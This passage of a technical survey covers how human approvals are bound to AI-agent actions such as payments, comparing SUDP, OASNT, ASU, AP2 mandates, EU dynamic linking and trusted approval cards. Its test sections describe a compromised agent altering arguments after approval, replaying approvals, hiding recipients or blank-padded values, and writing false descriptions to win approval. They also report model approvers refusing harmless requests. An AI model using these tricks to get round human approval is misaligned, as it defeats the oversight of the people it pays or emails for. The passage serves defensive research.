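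SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, was designed for a slightly different problem, which is how to let an agent use a password or access token without holding it. The agent proposes an operation, the user approves it, and a third party called the *custodian*, which stores the secret in encrypted form, carries out the operation. The approved operation, written o, has three parts. The first specifies the action, its target and its limits. The second names who may redeem the approval and who may receive an exported secret. The third sets an expiry time and a number of uses. An approval for invoice 83 would allow one use, while Yu and colleagues allow unlimited uses for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox.

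The custodian issues a random *freshness token* r for each request, and the user's device signs

```
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
```

where ‖ joins values end to end, and the label ties the signature to this protocol. To redeem the approval, the custodian uses up r, checks the expiry time and the other conditions, recomputes β from the operation it has received and verifies the signature.

Besides a signature, an SUDP approval carries a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the secret, so someone who copied the custodian's disk could not use the company's bank password. But while the custodian holds that key, it can decrypt everything it stores for that user, so the company has to trust it to do only what the bookkeeper approved. Yu and colleagues prove six of their seven security properties on paper and need special hardware for the seventh, which protects the custodian's memory while it works.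 Their software adds less than a millisecond to each call.

Thallapelly's OASNT token separates what other designs put into one digest. For invoice 83, its action digest would come from this string:

```
payment.transfer|amount=1200.00&currency=EUR&invoice=83&payee=(account number)
```

A second digest would cover the text that the bookkeeper's phone displays:

```
payment.transfer
amount: 1200.00
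currency: EUR
invoice: 83
payee: (account number)
```

An optional third digest covers the web request that will carry out the payment, including its address and body. The phone signs the digests together with a nonce, an issue time, an expiry time and its own assessment of whether someone has tampered with the phone. The signing key stays in secure hardware.

Thallapelly argues that checking the action digest alone isn't enough, because the system would accept an approval whose action digest was computed after the person had agreed to something different. The display digest lets the payment service check that the text the phone recorded describes this payment. It shows which text the phone signed, but not that the bookkeeper read it. The service must refuse a token without a display digest. When checking a particular web request, it must also refuse a token without a request digest, so an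 attacker can't avoid that check by leaving the digest out.

| Design | What the approver's key signs | What the service compares | When the approval counts as used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR 0030 | Nothing | Digest of the whole action | At execution |
| SUDP | The operation and the freshness token | The operation that the custodian received | Before the other checks, even if one fails |
| OASNT | The action, the displayed text and, optionally, the request | The service's own view of each | After every other check has passed |
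| ASU | The stored call, the identifier and the nonce | Any arguments that the agent sends again | Just before the stored call runs |

If a large payment needs two approvers, someone could combine a signature from this attempt with one from an attempt that the company abandoned last week. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another IETF draft, prevents this by having every approver sign the same random identifier for the attempt, chosen by a party that the payment service trusts. Each approver also signs the exact version of the policy and the address of the service that should accept the approval, so an approval meant for one payment service can't be used at another.

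### How much of the action to hash

Hashing every argument is the safest choice for payments, because the agent then can't change any of them after approval. Some designs deliberately cover less, such as a Go library documented on pkg.go.dev that signs the action's name and scope but not its arguments. A developer who wants to tie the approval to a particular target must put that target in a separate signed field. That may be fine for restarting a test server, but if the developer forgot the field for payments, the same approval would be valid for a payment of 1,200 or 12,000 euros.

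A complete digest also requires a clear description. If a payment call could contain two amounts, such as 10,000 and minus 10,000, a check that added them up would get a total of zero and treat the payment as small. ASU therefore allows at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together.

Companies may hesitate to put bank details into approval records that outsiders will read. Schrock's draft lets the description contain a *salted hash* of the account number instead, made by adding a random value to the number before hashing it. Without the random value, someone could hash every plausible account number and look for a match. The payment service must be able to recompute the hash from the real account number to check that the money is going to Northfield.

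ASU never includes the agent's explanation in the digest, because it isn't part of the payment. Schrock allows the content that the approver signs to include the agent's reason for asking, with up to 280 characters of free text. The record then shows which reason the agent gave.

A standing grant has to leave some arguments open. If the bookkeeper ticks "allow similar" in ASU, the gateway builds a grant from the approved payment, and the phone signs the grant's digest along with everything else. The grant can explicitly free only an amount, up to a limit, and free text, up to a certain length. All other arguments stay fixed. These always include accounts and recipients, so a grant for Northfield can't pay anyone else. The grant covers one tool in one session, and it has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total amount.

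### Which copy of the call runs

After the bookkeeper approves, the payment service can either run the copy of the call it stored earlier or accept a new copy from the agent and compare digests. Running the stored copy is simpler, because the agent has no further chance to change the arguments. This works only if the agent can't edit the stored copy, and several of the audited agent runtimes didn't prevent that.

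Comparing a new copy suits systems in which one service collects the approval and another carries out the action. In ZeroGate, for example, an approval service signs a pass for one exact action. An *adapter*, the component that prepares the outgoing request, then rebuilds the action from the final request, including its contents, and the gate lets the request through only if the rebuilt action matches the pass. This method also requires the services to agree on the canonical form and the company to trust the adapter to describe the real request. If the approved payment were 1,200 euros, a faulty adapter could describe that amount to the gate and send 12,000.

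The comparison also has to cover every route to the action. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agent features in the TYPO3 website system, describes a digest check in the code behind one approval screen. A second screen, the Tool Playground, used the same approval code but never supplied a digest, so calls approved there weren't checked against one. The comparison belongs in the shared code that every screen uses, so that new screens can't bypass it.

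The same record describes a second fault. If the system failed to save who had approved a call, it logged a warning and ran the call anyway, so a destructive action could run with no record of the decision. The fix is to save the approval before running the call, and not to run it if saving fails.

### Flags, shared keys and signatures

An approval can be a flag in a database, a code computed with a shared key, or a digital signature. A flag stored with a digest of the approved payment is enough to stop an agent from changing the payment if the agent can't write to the database. It is also the cheapest option for a company that trusts its own servers.

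A shared-key code also protects the record against people who can edit the database but don't have the key. Only a signature from the bookkeeper's phone can settle a dispute between the bookkeeper and the payment service, because the service could have created a flag or a code itself.

Even a signature identifies a key, not a person. Schrock points out that someone has to keep a directory of which key belongs to whom, and that the receipt is only as reliable as that directory. A receipt also can't show that the key's owner understood the payment or that the payment took place.

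### Expiry and single use

A matching digest doesn't mean the approval is recent, so designs also set an expiry time. Thallapelly recommends that the token expire within 120 seconds of being issued. The phone sets the expiry time, but the payment service must enforce its own maximum, or a tampered phone could make an approval last for months.

How long an approver has to answer depends on when the token is issued. In OASNT, the phone creates the token after the bookkeeper agrees, so the bookkeeper can take all weekend to answer. In SUDP, the custodian issues the freshness token with the approval request, and the token lasts only minutes. A bookkeeper who opened Friday's request on Monday would need a new token.

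To enforce single use, the service must check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. If these are separate steps, two copies that arrive at the same moment can both pass the check before either is marked, and Northfield gets 2,400 euros. ZeroGate records the nonce, updates any spending limit and saves a receipt in a single database transaction.

The designs differ on when to mark a token as used. SUDP uses up its freshness token first, so nobody gets a second attempt with the same token even if a later check fails. OASNT records the nonce last. Thallapelly's reason is that someone who intercepts a token could change one character and submit the damaged copy. If the service recorded the nonce before checking the signature, it would reject the damaged copy and then reject the genuine token as a repeat.

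Each choice suits its setting. SUDP assumes that its parties communicate over authenticated channels, so a stranger has little opportunity to submit a damaged copy. An OASNT token can travel by any route, so the payment service has to expect interference. A service that follows Thallapelly's order must still reject the token if it recorded the same nonce from another copy during the checks.

Enforcing single use also requires services to share one record of used approvals. Wang notes that two regional databases can each accept a copy of the same approval, because neither has a record of what the other accepted. The company can fix this by using one shared database or by naming in the approval the only region that may accept it. Schrock's draft likewise requires a live record at the service that carries out the action, since a service that checks a receipt offline can't tell whether it has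 already been used elsewhere.

The record of a used approval also doesn't prove that the money moved. In ZeroGate, the receipt means that the gate released the request, but the receipt can still exist if a crash kept the request from being sent.

### What the tests found

Kodathala and colleagues tested binding with a fully compromised simulated agent and simulated approvers. They used one gateway and switched individual protections on and off, so the versions differed only in which protections they had. They checked a mock ledger to decide whether an attack had worked and ignored what the agent reported.

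Four of their attacks took place after the approval. The agent changed the arguments, reused an approval that had already been used, applied a standing grant to a new recipient, or redirected a file link that the approved call relied on. All four attacks succeeded every time against a passkey approval that covered only the run or session. Changing arguments and redirecting links also succeeded every time against one-time codes. None of the four succeeded against ASU.

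Kodathala and colleagues call this result expected, and it does follow almost directly from the designs. An agent can use an approval that doesn't specify a payment for any payment, but it can't change the call when the gateway runs only the stored version. The tests show that the implementation works as designed, but they don't measure how often real attackers try this. An attacker who combined several techniques might also find a gap that these scripts missed.

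In the versions that bound the approval but didn't offer standing grants, the attempt to stretch a grant still succeeded 20 percent of the time. The changed payment appeared as an ordinary new request, and the simulated approver sometimes approved it without noticing the new recipient. The binding worked in those cases, since the payment that went through was the one approved.

Binding takes little time. On a laptop, excluding network delays, ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to hold a call for approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey signature.

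### What the proofs assume

Tests can cover only the attacks that someone thought of, so Kodathala and colleagues also modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol over any number of sessions. In the model, the agent chooses every call, sees every signature and can send any message to the gateway. Tamarin checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and every result matched the researchers' prediction.

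For ASU, Tamarin proved without any special assumptions that an approval can lead to at most one execution. It also proved that an action can run only if the human approved that action first, but this result depends on three assumptions. When the researchers removed them one at a time, Tamarin found an attack in each case.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
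| The approver decides from the trusted fields, not the agent's explanation | The explanation describes a small payment to a known person, while the call sends a larger sum to an attacker | Keeping the agent's text off the approval card, or clearly apart from the trusted fields |
| Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey | The agent registers its own key for a user who has none and approves its own calls | A one-time registration code that reaches the user outside the agent's channels |
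| The approval page is honest | The page shows one payment and has the phone sign another | Serving the page from the gateway, out of the agent's reach |

Even with a misleading explanation or a dishonest page, Tamarin could still prove that the user's phone had signed exactly the digest in the record, although the user might have believed they were approving something else. But if the agent can register its own key, that guarantee also fails, because the signature no longer comes from the user's device. A company that installs such a gateway should therefore register its users' passkeys before connecting the agent.

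The weaker designs help show what each part contributes. When the researchers removed the step that marks an approval as used, the design lost only its single-use guarantee. When they replaced the passkey with a shared-key code, it lost only the proof that a third party could check. An approval that didn't name the action still worked only once, but it could be used for the wrong action.

The proofs cover a model of the protocol, not the gateway's code. The model leaves out expiry times and the free text that a standing grant allows. It also assumes that different actions always produce different bytes and that nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. If a gateway joined its fields without escaping the separators, two different actions could produce the same bytes, and the gateway could accept the wrong payment even though the protocol was sound.

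## Payments: approval tied by rule to amount and payee

European Union law already requires a form of binding for online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical rules for banks and other payment companies, and its Article 5 contains a requirement called *dynamic linking*. The company that moves the money must comply, so the check happens on the server side, whatever program the customer uses.

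### Dynamic linking

Dynamic linking builds on *strong customer authentication*, in which the bank checks at least two of the following: something the payer knows (a password), something the payer has (a phone) and something the payer is (a fingerprint). A successful check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. For an online payment, Article 5 adds four conditions:

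- The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The bank may accept the code only for that amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering throughout.

Suppose the agent enters the payment for invoice 83 in the company's online bank. The bank's app on the bookkeeper's phone shows 1,200 euros and Northfield Ltd. The bookkeeper confirms with a fingerprint, and the app produces a code tied to that amount and payee. If the amount then changes to 12,000 euros, the bank has to reject the code. Even if the agent knows the bank password, it can't produce a code unless it controls the phone.

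Article 5 covers only the amount and the payee. If the payment reference changes from invoice 83 to invoice 84, the authentication code can stay valid, unless the bank chooses to bind the reference too. For a batch, the code has to be specific to the total and the list of payees. If the bookkeeper approves thirty invoices together, the wording doesn't require the code to cover how the total is divided among the suppliers. A bank can cover the individual amounts by linking the code to a digest of the whole batch. Showing the batch to the payer is harder, because one file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA).

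The bank also doesn't have to ask every time. The regulation lets it skip strong authentication for

- payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, although adding a payee to the list requires strong authentication;
- later payments in a series with the same amount and payee;
- payments of up to 30 euros, within a limit on their total or number since the last authentication;
- payments that the bank's risk analysis rates as low-risk, under certain conditions;
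- business payments through dedicated systems that the authorities consider at least as secure.

The exemption for trusted beneficiaries has no maximum amount. If Northfield is on the company's list, the bank may let a payment of 12,000 euros through without asking anyone. A company that wants a person to approve each payment therefore has to go beyond the legal minimum, either by asking the bank to confirm every payment or by adding its own check.

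### The mandates in AP2

Dynamic linking works best when the payer is there to confirm an exact amount. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases that an agent completes later, without the user. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

An approval in AP2 is a signed document called a *mandate*. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a *checkout mandate* proves to the seller that the agent may make a particular purchase, and a *payment mandate* proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Either kind can be *closed*, covering one finished purchase, or *open*, setting limits for a purchase that the agent will complete later. Version 0.1 used a different set of mandates. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), the user signed a free-form goal, the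 seller signed the cart, and the user's wallet signed the payment.

Besides the agent and the seller, AP2 has three roles. The *credential provider* holds the user's payment methods and issues payment tokens. The *payment processor* collects the money for the seller. The *trusted surface* is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate, and a language model must not run it. One company may play several roles.

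### Invoice 83 with the bookkeeper present

Google designed AP2 for shopping, so this example treats the invoice as a checkout and assumes that Northfield's billing system supports the protocol.

1. The agent asks Northfield's system for the bill and receives a signed checkout for invoice 83, for 1,200 euros.
2. The agent gets the available payment methods from the credential provider and picks one.
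3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and sends both to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows them to the bookkeeper. Once the bookkeeper agrees, it signs them.
5. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to Northfield, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
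7. The payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout and collects the money. Northfield and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The closed payment mandate would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "(digest of Northfield's signed checkout)",
  "payee": { "id": "northfield-83a1", "name": "Northfield Ltd" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 120000, "currency": "EUR" },
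  "payment_instrument": { "id": "(company account)", "type": "card" }
}
```

The first field gives the type of mandate and its version, and the amount is in cents. The checkout mandate contains the same digest as `transaction_id`, so if the agent presents this payment mandate with another bill, the check fails. AP2 doesn't need a canonical form for this step, because every party hashes the signed text exactly as Northfield sent it. UCP, a compatible shopping protocol, requires RFC 8785's canonical form for its own messages.

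This binding covers more than dynamic linking does because it includes everything in Northfield's checkout, even the invoice number. The set-up determines whether the agent can produce the approval by itself. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the agent's supplier to provide the trusted surface inside the same application and to sign with its own key instead of the user's. An attacker who controlled that application might then be able to approve payments. A company can avoid this by putting the trusted surface on the bookkeeper's phone and keeping the signing key there.

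### Invoice 83 with the bookkeeper away

Now suppose the bookkeeper is about to go on holiday and expects a bill from Northfield for about 1,200 euros. Before leaving, the bookkeeper approves an open checkout mandate and this open payment mandate:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "northfield-83a1", "name": "Northfield Ltd" }] },
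    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 150000 },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(digest of the open checkout mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "exp": "(expiry time)"
}
```

The `cnf` field identifies the agent's key, so nobody else can use the mandate. When the bill arrives, Northfield signs a checkout as before. The agent then writes the closed mandates, signs them with its own key and sends them with the open ones. Each closed mandate contains a digest that ties it to its open mandate.

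| Who checks | When | What they check in both cases | What they add when the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if there is one | Before issuing the payment token | Signature on the payment mandate | Payee, amount and other payment limits |
| Seller | Before completing the sale | The checkout mandate matches the latest checkout | Permitted sellers and items |
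| Payment processor | Before collecting the money | The token belongs to this checkout | The link to the open mandates |

The credential provider rejects a bill for 12,000 euros because the limit is 1,500. A bill for 1,450 passes, even though the bookkeeper expected 1,200, because the bookkeeper approved a range. If the seller or the credential provider can't determine whether a bill meets a limit, it can return the error `unresolved_constraint`. The bookkeeper then has to approve the closed mandates in person.

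An open mandate fits poorly with Article 5, which requires a code for the specific amount the payer agreed to. The bookkeeper agreed only to a maximum, so a European bank might still have to ask the bookkeeper about the 1,200 euros, unless an exemption applies or the payment falls outside the rule. AP2 allows the bank to do this through its usual checks, but the payment then waits until the bookkeeper answers.

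AP2 is less strict about reusing an open mandate than about changing it. The agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. This rule relies on the agent to comply, even though AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a possible attacker. The specification allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. The credential provider should therefore record each open mandate as used when it issues a token, unless the mandate explicitly permits repeat payments.

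### Tests of the limits

Kodathala and colleagues ran attacks against the limit checks in version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code, and the checks rejected them all. Like a call in ASU, a mandate can contain only one amount. The code compares payees by identifier, so a payment to another company using Northfield's name fails. The agent also couldn't change a payee or currency that the open mandate had fixed.

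They found two weaknesses around those checks. One is that AP2's sample approval card displays the payee's name, which the seller chooses, while the mandate binds the payee's identifier. Two companies could both appear as "Northfield Ltd", and a bookkeeper who approved the wrong one would have signed a valid mandate. The card should also show something the seller can't choose freely, such as a verified account number.

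The other weakness is that the reference code doesn't store earlier payments, even though an open mandate can permit repeated payments up to a total budget. The company that integrates the code has to store them and supply the running total. Without that total, two payments of 1,200 euros would both pass under a budget of 2,000 euros. The credential provider can fix this by updating the total in the same step in which it issues the token. It also has to check that the units match, because AP2 payment amounts are in whole cents but its example budget is 1000.00 dollars.

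Kodathala and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the sample code or its integrators, not to the signed mandate. That seems fair, but a company that copies the sample code will have the same weaknesses.

### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

The signatures protect a purchase only once someone has signed it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined the steps before signing, when the agent reads catalogues, calls tools and exchanges messages with sellers' agents. They listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 across five ways of deploying it, and rated eight as high-risk in at least one. They had no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight. They conclude that a purchase with valid signatures may not reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind it.

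According to its documentation, AP2 similarly assumes that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions from misleading a model, and it relies on the mandate's limits to cap the damage. With the mandate above, a misled agent could at worst overpay Northfield by 300 euros. A mandate allowing any seller and up to 5,000 euros would offer much less protection. The agent also drafts the limits, so planted text could widen them before the bookkeeper sees them. The bookkeeper therefore has to read an open mandate at least as carefully as a bill.

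Even narrow limits can permit the wrong combination of payments. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies batches that may change after the user has left. Its example has payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, which fits invoice 83 if each unit is 100 euros. The bookkeeper approves 1,200 euros to Northfield and 400 to each of three other suppliers. Because suppliers sometimes change banks, the bookkeeper also approves one alternative account for each, provided at most one account changes. Northfield has changed banks, but the payment service can't verify this before the payments are due.

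An obvious safeguard is to cap the total that may go to alternative accounts. The cap has to be at least 1,200 euros, or Northfield couldn't be paid at its new account. But the other three suppliers' payments also add up to 1,200, so a compromised agent could send all three to alternative accounts and Northfield's money to its old one. All 2,400 euros would go astray, each payment with a valid approval. If the service instead allows only one payment to an alternative account, the most that can go astray is 1,600 euros. In general, with at most *q* changes, the worst case is

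```
D = max ( Σ aᵢ  +  Σ bⱼ )
         i∈I      j∈J        I and J disjoint, each with at most q payments
```

Here *I* is the set of payments to an outdated account, *J* is the set of payments to an alternative account nobody selected, and *a* and *b* are the amounts. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can do better if it allows every approved version of the batch and the service can't tell which version is current, because the agent could carry out another approved version in full. A trusted check of the current version before payment removes the risk.

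In their simulations, counting changes instead of capping their total reduced the worst-case loss by 3 to 17 percent, depending on the payment amounts. They don't claim that every AP2 deployment is exposed, since AP2 has its own safeguards against overlapping mandates, and they ran their working test on a different system.

### When the payment system can't read the mandate

A mandate also has to reach a component that can refuse the payment. With cards, the company that issued the payment token checks the seller, the amount and the expiry time. AP2 can also use a protocol called x402 to pay in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to an ordinary one such as the dollar. The *token contract*, the blockchain program that moves the money, makes the last check on these payments. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this program enforces only the fields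 the user's wallet signed and has no access to the rest of the mandate. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* similarly notes that in x402 the mandate never reaches the party that verifies the payment.

You et al. compared 12 ways of authorising such a payment and ran 31,800 trials on local copies of the deployed programs. The usual x402 signature fixes the payee, the amount and the time window, but not the order. If Northfield had sent two invoices for 1,200 euros each, one signature could count as payment for either. Replacing the signature's random nonce with a digest of the mandate's terms prevented this in every trial.

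Anyone who obtains the signature normally used to approve a payment can submit that payment. In a sample of 26,653 payments on one blockchain, 98.7 percent went through a route that allows this. The money still goes to the payee named in the signature, so a thief couldn't redirect it. But if a mandate names who may submit the payment, this route doesn't enforce that term. When a separate company submits payments for the seller, enforcing it usually takes an extra contract that receives the money and forwards it. This binds the payment more tightly, but the user's wallet then shows the contract's address instead of the seller's, so the user may find the payment harder to recognise.

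### Email, files and code

Amount and payee summarize a payment well because they determine how much money leaves and who gets it. Other actions have no such pair of fields. An email to the right person can include the wrong attachment or a blind copy to the wrong person. A file change may matter because of one line in the middle, and a program change may matter because of other code that depends on it.

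Kodathala and colleagues use dynamic linking as their template for such actions, but extend it from the payee and the amount to the complete effect. For comparison, they also built a version of their gateway that binds every argument but shows the approver only those two fields, so the approver's signature also covers details the approver never saw.

AP2's closed mandate, which covers the seller's whole checkout, is easier to adapt than the two-field rule. A mail server could bind an approval to all the recipients, the text and a digest of each attachment.

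Open mandates are much harder to adapt. A payment service can check whether 1,200 is less than 1,500, but a mail server has no similar test for whether a message is suitable. It can restrict recipients or forbid attachments, but the agent could still send Northfield the payroll figures in the body of an email.

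## What the approver is shown

Binding ensures that the payment service carries out exactly what the bookkeeper signed, but not that the bookkeeper understood it. If the screen shows 1,200 euros to Northfield while the phone signs a payment to somebody else's account, every check still passes and the wrong person is paid.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signature researchers were discussing this problem in the 1990s. They call the requirement "what you see is what you sign", a phrase that Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined in 1998. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, it means that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that the signer can't sign a tampered document.

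On paper, people sign the page they read. A digital signature covers a string of bits, and software has to turn those bits into letters before anyone can read them. For this reason, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" and propose a more exact requirement:

```
F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)
```

F_S stands for the steps that turn the document into what the signer sees, and F_V for the steps that turn it into what a later verifier sees. The sign ≡ means that both displays have the same meaning, even if they look different. For example, a faxed order is still valid if the received copy is blurred, as long as it is complete and unambiguous.

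Ordinary documents can easily fail this test. Alsaid and Mitchell's *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* discusses files containing small programs that change the displayed text after someone has signed, while the signature stays valid. One remedy is to sign only plain text. Another is to convert the document to an image that the user approves and signs, which works well but makes the document larger and less flexible. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* presents a trustworthy display for one format, XML.

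A good viewer is still only as reliable as the computer it runs on. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to establish that nobody has interfered with the machine. *Annex II Requirements for Qualified Electronic Signature Creation Devices*, part of the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic signatures, forbids such a device to alter the data or prevent the signer from seeing it before signing, but doesn't require the device itself to display the data.

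A tool call should be easier to display than a word-processor file because it is a short list of named values, but many systems let the agent describe it. When the bookkeeper approves a payment, the payment service takes the verifier's place, so the text on the screen has to match what the service will do. An agent's description can't guarantee this because it isn't computed from the call. The model writes the description and the arguments separately, and nothing ensures that they match, even when there is no attack. If the agent is compromised, the attacker controls both the description and the arguments.

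### Two cards for invoice 83

Suppose the agent's call would pay 1,200 euros to an account that doesn't belong to Northfield. An approval card written by the agent might look like this:

```
APPROVAL REQUEST
Pay Northfield Ltd 1,200 euros for invoice 83.
```

The bookkeeper has no reason to refuse. The sentence matches the invoice, and the one wrong detail is missing.

A *trusted card* is one that code outside the agent's reach generates from the call itself. For the same payment, a card in the style of the ASU gateway would look roughly like this:

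```
PAY 1200.00 EUR to "(account ending 4471)"
Warning: first payment to this account

Arguments (names chosen by the agent, values as they will be used)
  arg.account:   "(account ending 4471)"   [account]
  arg.amount:    1200.00                   [amount]
  arg.currency:  "EUR"                     [currency]
  arg.invoice:   "83"                      [text]
  arg.payee:     "Northfield Ltd"          [text]

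Requested by billing-agent for bookkeeper

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false)
  Pay Northfield Ltd 1,200 euros for invoice 83.
```

Few bookkeepers know a supplier's account number by heart, so the warning probably helps more here than the number. A payment service with its own supplier records could do better than a general gateway by warning that this isn't Northfield's account on record.

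Kodathala and colleagues compared the two types of card on an email. The user had asked the agent to send a report to their boss, but the call also blind-copied a stranger, which the agent's description left out. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the trusted card. One model explained its approval with "The action matches the user's request exactly", which was true of the action the agent had described.

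### Rules for a sound card

Even trusted code can produce a misleading card, because the agent still chooses the card's values and often the argument names. ASU's card follows six rules, each of which gives it a property that a carelessly designed card lacks.

1. The card shows the type of each value and puts text in quotation marks. Otherwise the setting `true` and the word "true" look the same, although a service may treat them differently.
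2. The card makes hidden characters visible. Some characters are blank, and others reverse the order of the text around them, so part of a value can disappear from the screen. ASU replaces a run of blanks with a marker giving their number. It also shortens long values, with a warning and a button that shows the rest.
3. Names chosen by the agent stay in their own section, with the prefix `arg.` in front. Without this separation, an argument named "Verified by client" could pass for a statement by the gateway.
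4. The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call. If the card shows only the main recipient, the approver can miss a second one in a minor field. ASU also checks each of them for first-time use.
5. The card flags any command that contains program code, because a harmless-looking command name reveals little about what such code does.
6. The agent's explanation sits in a box labeled untrusted, which stays closed until the approver opens it.

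These rules share an aim, which is that two different actions must never produce the same card:

```
card(A) = card(A′)   only if   A = A′
```

ASU has an automated test for this. AP2's sample card, which identifies a payee only by name, doesn't meet this aim.

Most developers have to write such a card themselves. In the audit of ten agent runtimes, only OpenClaw came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits length. Its card also hides passwords and other secrets. The other runtimes that keep the arguments as structured data leave the display to the developer, and the Model Context Protocol's Python library passes on even hidden characters unchanged. Most of the attacks that worked against real designs in the study exploited the display.

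### Tests with a false description

Kodathala and colleagues measured the card's effect with simulated approvers and with language models, but not with people. Their figures therefore don't measure how often a bookkeeper would notice a wrong account number.

The first experiment used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its user's task. The researchers took the correct calls for each task and inserted the attacker's calls before the last important one. This gave 609 pairs of user task and attack, covering office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. In every pair, the agent described the attacker's call as the one the user was waiting for.

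| Simulated approver | Agent-written card | Trusted card | Trusted card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares everything on the card with the task | 54% of attacks succeed | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it is visible | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The drop from 54 to 3 percent in the first row is a best case, because that approver compares the card with the gateway's own rendering of the right call, which no person could do. The 609 pairs reuse only 26 different attacks, so the uncertainty is wider than the number of pairs suggests. The range is 42 to 65 percent for the agent-written card and up to 11 percent for the trusted one. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. In the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 67 percent to zero.

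One-time codes did no better than the agent-written card, because the approver again had only the agent's description to go on.

As the second row shows, the trusted card achieves nothing if the bookkeeper skips the account number and reads only the agent's friendly sentence at the bottom. Removing the agent's explanation fixes this, but it leaves an honest agent nowhere to say why it is making an unusual payment. ASU's closed box is a compromise between showing the explanation and removing it.

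An imperfect simulated approver read only the prominent parts of the card and overlooked differences at rates the researchers chose. For example, it missed a changed name in an email address 20 percent of the time and a plainly different domain 5 percent of the time. In a scripted test, the agent said it was sending a report to the boss but addressed it to an attacker. The attack succeeded every time with the agent-written card and 10 percent of the time with the trusted one. Because the error rates were assumed, this result mostly shows that the benefit doesn't require a perfect reader.

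The same approver also used a shorter card that showed only a payee and an amount. With truthful descriptions, 20 percent of attacks succeeded with the shorter card, compared with 6 percent with the full card. The shorter card left out the text of emails and any extra recipients.

### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues could test this type of approver directly. They tested 15 recent models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked a little suspicious, such as a large payment that the user had asked for. In each case, the model received the user's request and the approval request for one action. The approval request came in three versions: the agent's description, the trusted card, and the trusted card without the explanation. They ran each version four times per model,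 for a total of 6,120 decisions.

The models refused 30 percent of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the trusted card. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best with the descriptions, refusing 52 percent, but even the weakest model refused 90 percent with the card.

A stronger model can't solve this, because the information isn't in the description. When the agent hid a second recipient, padded a value with blanks or lied about the action, no model caught the attack from the description, but all of them caught it from the card. When an attack used a web address with a look-alike letter, the models caught 96 percent of these attacks from the description, because the agent had copied the address into it. The card worked least well when a wrong value was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models caught 88 percent of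 those.

The improvement came with some false alarms. When shown the description, no model refused a harmless request, but when shown the card, the models refused 16 percent, ranging from none for Gemini 4 Argon to 39 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro. Most of these refusals were caused by markers the researchers had put in the emails, such as `<report placeholder>`, which the card displayed and the description didn't. Of 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, and leaving those out reduces the rate to about 2 percent.

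The placeholders can't explain the improvement in catching attacks, though. Even if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92 percent of attacks with the card. The false alarms do point to a practical problem. If the payment to Northfield carries an internal code instead of a readable reference, a trusted card will display the code, and an approver may reasonably object to it.

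Once these models had the card, removing the agent's explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. They behaved more like the simulated approver that compared the details than the one that believed the agent, but people may not.

### A passkey signs what it cannot display

The phone's fingerprint prompt doesn't show the payment because the part of the phone that signs never receives the details. Under W3C's current standard, *Web Authentication* (2026), the browser sends only a hash to the *authenticator*, the part of the phone or security key that holds the passkey. The prompt can show the account and the website, but the authenticator can't recover "1,200 euros to Northfield" from the hash.

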